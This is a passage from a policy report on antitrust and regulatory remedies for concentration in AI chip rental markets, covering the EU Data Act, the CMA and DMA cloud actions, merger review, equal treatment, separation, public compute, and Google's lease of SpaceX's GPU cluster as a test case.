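The checks could increase market concentration. If every seller needed a compliance team that cost $2 million a year, this would add about 15 cents to each GPU-hour for a reseller with 1,500 chips, about 3 cents for a seller with 8,000, and almost nothing for a hyperscaler. At a rent of $2.20 per GPU-hour, the reseller's extra cost would be about 7% of its revenue. A shared checking service could spread that cost across many small sellers, and certificates that tenants could reuse with other sellers would avoid repeated checks.

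## Remedies for a market with few sellers

Customer checks may catch some misuse, but they leave the same few companies in control of AI chips. Governments that want to weaken the large sellers can make it easier for customers to leave, set rules for named companies, review mergers and partnerships, require sellers to treat customers equally, separate cloud companies from AI laboratories, or build public computing capacity. Most of these remedies are older than the trade in spare capacity, and some are poorly suited to it.

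Google's lease of about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX is a good test case for remedies. An established cloud company is renting the surplus cluster of a rival AI developer, and smaller tenants may have lost the chance to rent those chips from a new seller. A remedy makes a difference if it gives small tenants access to more of the chips or limits what Google can do with its control over them.

### Leaving a cloud provider

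The EU's Data Act tackles lock-in, the costs that keep a customer with its first supplier. The Act's rules on switching have applied since 12 September 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave, and then has 30 days to help it move. If moving within 30 days is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months but has to justify the delay. A seller of raw capacity must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new provider's machines.

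Until 12 January 2027, a cloud provider may charge a customer for switching away, but no more than the switch costs the provider. From that date, it may not charge for switching at all. The ban includes egress fees, which cloud companies charge for sending data out of their systems. A customer that uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay for transfers between them, at cost.

These fees are a small part of what it costs a tenant to move its AI work. Suppose Fennel, the invented start-up with 1,500 chips, has a million gigabytes of data and its seller charges five cents a gigabyte. Fennel would pay $50,000 in egress fees to leave, about 2% of one month's rent at $2.20 per GPU-hour. In the earlier example, moving cost Fennel $3.3 million in engineering time and lost sales, and the Data Act would remove very little of that.

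Minimum commitments are a bigger obstacle to switching for large tenants. The Act does not count early-termination penalties as switching charges, so a tenant with a contract like Anthropic's could move its data for free and still owe Google the minimum. The Act also forbids providers from obstructing switching, and a court might strike down a penalty that made leaving pointless, but none seems to have done so yet.

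A good reason to allow some penalties for leaving early is that banning them all could hurt the smaller sellers most. Neoclouds borrow against long contracts, and lenders would hesitate if every tenant could leave after two months, whereas a hyperscaler can pay for chips from its other profits.

It is also doubtful whether the Act covers the largest leases. It applies to services that give customers in the EU on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, with little effort by the provider. Hourly rental fits that description, but a cluster that one tenant negotiates for and has to itself fits it much less well.

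Evidence on the effect of lower fees is thin. In early 2024, well before the Act applied, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging egress fees to customers that left them completely. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still found that switching was extremely rare, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026). Some of the CMA's evidence predated the change, but the CMA also found technical barriers that free transfers do not remove. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so software written for one needs work before it runs on another.

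### Voluntary promises in Britain

The CMA can also write rules for a single company once it has given that company "strategic market status", which requires substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. The CMA's inquiry into cloud services found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the British market. Microsoft was charging Amazon and Google much more for its business software than it charged customers who ran it on Microsoft's own cloud, Azure. This made the two rival clouds less attractive to anyone who needed that software.

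In the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, the inquiry group recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating both companies with a view to giving them this status. The CMA's board decided otherwise on 31 March 2026. It accepted voluntary changes from both companies and opened an investigation only into Microsoft's business software.

According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the two companies offered to remove or reduce egress fees for customers who switch or use several clouds, and to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds. They would connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. They would also apply in Britain the technical standards they adopt to comply with the Data Act. In *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026), Microsoft promised to make its changes promptly.

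Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the board's decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that such promises are hard to enforce. Macfarlanes' legal analysis supports him. Without a designation, competitors have no formal right to take part, and the CMA has no statutory means of enforcing the promises and would have to begin a full investigation before imposing anything. Smaller providers had also complained that public contracts favour the largest companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* (2026), and lower egress fees do not address that complaint.

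In its first review, on 16 October, the CMA described the steps that Amazon and Microsoft had taken but concluded that more could be done to improve customers' choice, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The same day, it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software. In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on identity and access management, the software that controls who may use an account, and on Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines.

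None of this concerns the supply of AI chips. In 2025 the CMA thought AI still had a limited effect on competition between cloud providers but expected the effect to grow, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance*.

### Gatekeeper rules in the EU

The European Commission used its formal powers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which lets it designate a large platform as a "gatekeeper" if businesses depend on the platform to reach their customers. A gatekeeper has to follow a fixed list of duties and bans. On 18 November 2025 the Commission began to investigate whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure were gatekeepers, and on 8 December 2026 it designated both, according to El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026). The companies have until June 2027 to comply. Amazon plans to challenge the decision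 in court.

Neither service met the DMA's numerical thresholds, such as those for user numbers. In its preliminary findings of June, the Commission relied instead on the two companies' size, investment and long lead in the market, and on their customers' high switching costs. It also found that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). That is a much stronger view of AI's role than the CMA had taken eleven months earlier.

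The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, considers the designations disproportionate. ICLE (2026) argues that the Data Act already deals with switching, and that Britain studied the same companies more thoroughly and settled for promises. AWS objects that the rules threaten investment and innovation in Europe, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026). The Data Act does address switching fees, but the DMA does more than help customers leave.

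The most useful duty for an AI developer in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars a gatekeeper from competing with business customers by using the non-public data they generate on its platform. Once this duty applies to AWS in June 2027, Amazon may not use its records of Anthropic's growth on the platform to plan its own models. The DMA also forbids disproportionate conditions for ending a service. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide turnover for a breach, or 20% for repeated breaches, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* (2026). Its first fines were much smaller, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

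Other duties fit AI computing poorly. The DMA's ban on favouring one's own services applies to rankings, such as search results. It does not plainly stop a cloud company from giving its own laboratory the newest chips first. The European Commission suspected that the DMA's list of duties might not suit the cloud, and its *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced a separate investigation of that question. The Commission does not seem to have published a result.

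The designations also leave out Google Cloud, and Microsoft has complained about this. The choice makes sense judged by cloud sales, because AWS and Azure are the two largest services in the EU, but it makes much less sense for AI. Google owned more AI chips at the end of 2025 than either Amazon or Microsoft, and it has the strongest AI laboratory of the three. Unless Amazon's court challenge succeeds, EU law will protect Anthropic against Amazon's use of Anthropic's data from June 2027, but it will not provide the same protection against Google's use.

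### Mergers, minority stakes and very large leases

Merger control can prevent a loss of competition, which is easier than restoring competition later. It is weak in this market because it covers only certain transactions, which usually don't include ordinary leases.

In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids a company to acquire shares or assets if this may substantially reduce competition, and a sufficiently long or exclusive right to use an asset can count as acquiring it. But the antitrust agencies learn about most deals because companies have to report large acquisitions in advance. Whether a lease must be reported depends largely on whether the tenant takes on the benefits and risks of ownership. Google does not take these on, because it pays by the month, SpaceX gets the machines back, and from 2027 either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

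The European Commission can review a transaction only if it brings a lasting change of control over a business. A long lease of a whole business can do that, but a lease that either side can end in three months almost certainly cannot.

In Britain, a deal counts as a merger only if the activities being combined amount to an "enterprise", which is more than bare equipment. Eurotunnel bought three ferries from SeaFrance, a bankrupt operator. Although the ferries had stopped sailing, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the authorities could treat the purchase as a merger, because Eurotunnel had acquired enough of the old business to restart it. By that reasoning, a hyperscaler that took over a cluster with its engineers and tenants might be making a reviewable acquisition, whereas Google took only the use of machines.

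Even if an authority counted Google's lease as an acquisition, the outcome would depend on the market it chose. Suppose each of the 110,000 GPUs equals 2.5 H100s, so the cluster equals 275,000. The concentration index would then rise as it does in a merger:

| Market | Google's share | Cluster's share | Increase in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | 25% | 1.4% | about 69 |
| All chips of companies that rent them out | 33% | 1.8% | about 120 |
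| The same, with half of Google's chips | 20% | 2.2% | about 86 |

The lease exceeds the American guidelines' 100-point threshold in one of the three markets, and only if every chip Google owns is counted as available for rent.

Minority stakes are slightly easier to review, at least in Britain. The CMA can examine a stake that gives an investor "material influence" over a company's policy. It may look at any holding of 15% or more, and at smaller ones if there are other ties. Anthropic's agreement with Google caps Google's stake at 14.99%. In 2024 the CMA decided that Google's investment and supply of computing power together did not give it material influence over Anthropic. It also decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for review, because Anthropic's British business was too small. That reason would probably not apply today, but the CMA would still have to show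 that Amazon had influence.

In the United States, buyers of non-voting shares generally do not have to report the purchase until they convert the shares into voting ones. Amazon and Google could therefore invest billions in Anthropic without a merger filing, though antitrust agencies can also investigate unreported deals.

Authorities can miss a relationship made up of several small ties. Google bought a stake in SpaceX in 2015, now rents a large cluster from it, and competes with it in AI. Each tie may be too weak to count as control on its own. The British test is the best suited to such cases because it considers all the ties together.

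A government could close the gap by requiring companies to report leases above a certain size, regardless of who has control. The main drawback would be delay, which is expensive in a shortage. At Google's rent, leaving the cluster idle for 30 days would cost $920 million. But SpaceX had almost four months between signing the lease and the delivery deadline, so a review could have taken place in that time without leaving any chips idle.

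### Equal treatment

A supplier that serves its own laboratory first can weaken a rival tenant without breaking the tenant's contract. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the industry into layers, from chips through cloud computing and models to applications. They argue that a few companies dominate the lower layers and can use that position to favour their own businesses further up. They would borrow rules from railways, telephone networks and other utilities, which had to serve all customers on equal terms. Ordinary antitrust cases, by contrast, take years and deal with past conduct.

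The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* makes a European case for "cloud neutrality". As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States has imposed a general duty of equal treatment on sellers of AI computing power.

Such a duty is hard to write for a scarce product. Suppose a hyperscaler receives 100,000 new chips, its laboratory asks for 80,000 and outside tenants ask for 120,000. If the rule divides chips in proportion to requests, the laboratory gets 40,000 and the tenants get 60,000. But if the laboratory asks for 180,000 instead, it gets 60,000. The tenants can exaggerate too, but they have to pay an outside company for what they receive, while the laboratory's payment stays inside the hyperscaler.

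Requiring equal prices has the same weakness. Suppose a chip costs the hyperscaler $3 an hour and everyone, including its own laboratory, pays $5. The tenant spends $5, but the laboratory's payment goes to another division of the same company, which spends only $3 overall. A regulator would therefore have to check whether the laboratory could make a profit at $5. That would be hard to judge, because a laboratory investing in its next model may legitimately lose money for years.

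Equal treatment would work best for things an outsider can time or count, such as delivery dates, repair times and access to new chip models, and worst for price.

### Separating the cloud from the laboratory

Separation removes the motive for favouritism. Narechania and Sitaraman point to precedents in other regulated industries. In 1906, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, to stop them from undercutting the mines and factories that depended on them. A similar rule for AI would make Google put its cloud business and Google DeepMind under different owners. It would probably also make cloud companies sell their stakes in developers such as Anthropic.

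Such a rule would eliminate spare capacity in the sense used so far. If SpaceX had to spin off its data centres, the new company would not use any of the chips itself, and Grok's developers would have to bid for them against Anthropic and Google.

Opponents argue that separation can raise prices, and a standard economic model shows how. Suppose the price of an AI service is 100 minus the quantity sold, and the computing for each unit costs 10. A single company that owns both the chips and the model does best by selling 45 units at 55. If it is split into two companies that each have a monopoly, the chip owner does best by charging the developer 55 per unit, and the developer then does best by selling 22.5 units at 77.5. Customers pay more and get half as much because each company adds its own margin.

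The problem goes away if developers compete hard. They then pass computing on at cost, the chip owner still charges 55, and customers again buy 45 units. So separation does least damage when there are many good developers, and it could be harmful if only two or three remain.

The objection about investment is harder to dismiss. A company with its own laboratory risks less when it orders chips, because it can use any it can't rent out. Google also designs its TPUs partly around what its own researchers need. Separated companies could reproduce some of these advantages by contract, as Anthropic and Broadcom have tried, but the contracts are long, expensive and risky for both sides.

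A tenant could also lose some protection. Amazon would have less to lose by harming Anthropic if it held no stake in the company, although it would also have much less reason to do so if it had no laboratory of its own.

### Compulsory access in telecoms

Telephone networks offer the longest record of such rules, and it shows that businesses that depend on compulsory access can disappear when the rules are withdrawn. The American Telecommunications Act of 1996 made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks at regulated prices to competitors, who signed up millions of customers over the leased lines. Then the courts rejected some of the rules, and between 2003 and 2005 the Federal Communications Commission withdrew many of the competitors' leasing rights. In 2005 AT&T and MCI, two long-distance companies that had relied heavily on leased lines, agreed to sell themselves to local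 telephone companies.

Britain had more success with a milder form of separation. In 2005 BT, the former state monopoly, agreed to put its local lines into a division called Openreach. BT's own retail business had to order the same products as its competitors, at the same prices and through the same systems. This made favouritism easier to detect, because a slow system would slow BT down too. Competitors had taken over well under half a million lines in 2005 and more than five million by the end of 2008.

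How much customers gained is less clear. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) found that the new competitors brought faster connections but no lasting increase in the share of British homes with broadband. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) studied more than 70 operators in 20 countries over ten years and found that access rules reduced investment by individual companies and by the industry as a whole.

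The case for compulsory access is weaker for AI chips than for telephone lines. A second cluster adds useful capacity, whereas a second set of wires to every house is wasteful. Bad terms would also reduce the supply of chips much sooner, because their owners have to decide every few years whether to buy again. A copper line lasts for decades, so its owner may keep it in service even if the rent is disappointing. Sites with a very large grid connection are more like telephone lines, because competitors cannot easily copy them. If a government wanted to try equal treatment, Openreach would be a better model than the American rules, because it left investment decisions with the owner and gave competitors the same service as the owner's own business.

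### Public compute

A government can also buy chips and offer access to them itself. This helps researchers and small companies that the market serves badly, and a large enough public supply would give customers an alternative when private providers raise prices.

The American National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. Its government machines equalled at most several thousand H100s. Companies donated more, including $20 million in credits for Microsoft's cloud. At $2.20 per GPU-hour, those credits would pay for about 1,040 chips for a year. The pilot has supported several hundred projects, but a public resource that relies on such gifts still depends on the large sellers. In 2025, the Department of Energy announced plans for a much larger system, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

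Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The government wants its AI Research Resource to reach 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030, roughly 20 times Isambard-AI's capacity of about 21.

The EU already has JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 chips similar to Isambard's. It also plans AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and private investors would provide much of the money. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. That comes to about €43,000 per chip, which would also have to pay for buildings and power.

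The table converts these plans into H100-equivalents, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5. The lower figure for the gigafactories assumes chips no faster than an H100, and the higher figure assumes Blackwells.

| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Compared with Google's fleet at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, open | about 5,400 | 0.1% |
| JUPITER, open | about 24,000 | 0.5% |
| British target for 2030 | about 109,000 | 2% |
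| Solstice, planned | about 250,000 | 5% |
| SpaceX's Colossus 1 | about 300,000 | 6% |
| Seven EU gigafactories, planned | 700,000–1,750,000 | 14–35% |
| Anthropic's use, end of 2025 | about 1,190,000 | 24% |
| Google | about 5,000,000 | 100% |

The comparison overstates the relative size of the public plans, because private fleets will have grown a great deal by the time governments finish building. The seven gigafactories together would need only about 3% of the chip shipments JPMorgan expects in 2027.

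During a shortage, public buying also adds less supply than it seems to. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, 100,000 chips for a gigafactory are 100,000 fewer for other buyers. The purchase changes who gets the chips, which matters a lot to a university group that needs 500 of them and cannot sign a five-year contract, but it will hardly affect the rent that Anthropic pays.

### Google's lease under each remedy

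Most of the remedies would leave the test case as it is.

| Remedy | Position in December 2026 | Effect on Google's lease from SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Applies; switching charges end on 12 January 2027 | None on the lease, but Google's European cloud customers can leave more easily |
| British conduct rules | Voluntary promises by Amazon and Microsoft | None |
| Digital Markets Act | AWS and Azure designated on 8 December | None, because it leaves out Google Cloud and SpaceX |
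| Merger review | Existing law | Probably outside its reach |
| Equal treatment | Proposal | Could open part of the cluster to other tenants |
| Separation | Proposal | Ends the rivalry between landlord and tenant, but Google could still take every chip |
| Public capacity | Small, with larger plans | None, unless a government outbids Google |

Outbidding Google would mean paying more than its current rent of about $11 billion a year, which is already more than the annual budget of the National Science Foundation.

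Two changes could make a real difference for smaller tenants. If authorities could review very large leases, they might approve this one on condition that SpaceX kept some chips for those tenants. A duty of equal treatment could have a similar effect by requiring SpaceX to offer the cluster in smaller blocks before accepting a single tenant.

Dividing the cluster among small tenants would cost SpaceX money, because they cost more to find and serve and are more likely to go bankrupt. Since SpaceX cut its prices in November, small tenants also no longer pay much more per chip than Google does. The price cut weakens the case for intervening, because small tenants can already rent more cheaply than before. The case is stronger for very large connected clusters, where Musk reports that rents are still rising, but those clusters lose their value when a regulator splits them up.

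### More choice and harder tracing

Dividing the cluster Google rents from SpaceX among many tenants would help competition but make oversight harder. If each tenant had 1,500 chips, SpaceX would have about 73 tenants to check instead of one, and any of them might sublet.

Easier switching creates a similar conflict. A customer that one seller is investigating can take its work elsewhere, as Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly planned to. The Data Act also requires a provider to guarantee that it will erase a departing customer's exportable data, including some data about how the customer used the service. This protects customers' secrets but may destroy data an investigator needs. Lawmakers who want sellers to keep records of chip-hours should specify that sellers must keep them after a customer switches.

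A duty to serve everyone could weaken sellers' responsibility for what their customers do. A compute seller that had to accept every tenant would have a stronger claim to be treated like a telephone company than the platforms in *Twitter v. Taamneh* had. An equal-treatment rule therefore needs an exception for tenants that fail an identity check or cause serious harm. Somebody other than the seller should decide disputed cases, because a seller could use the exception against a rival.

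Separating cloud companies from AI laboratories and building public capacity conflict less with oversight. A cloud company without a laboratory can examine a developer's orders without learning a competitor's plans. Users have to apply for time on a public operator's machines, so the operator usually knows who they are and what they propose to do. However, some researchers will not want a government to approve their projects.

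Measures that make tenants easier to trace can also strengthen the large sellers. Requiring resellers to name their tenants would do this, and identity systems can too. A tenant that has set up all its accounts, permissions and records in one company's system has another reason to stay, which may be why the CMA is asking about identity and access management. If tenants could carry their identity records from one cloud to another, switching would be easier and investigators could follow a tenant when it moved.
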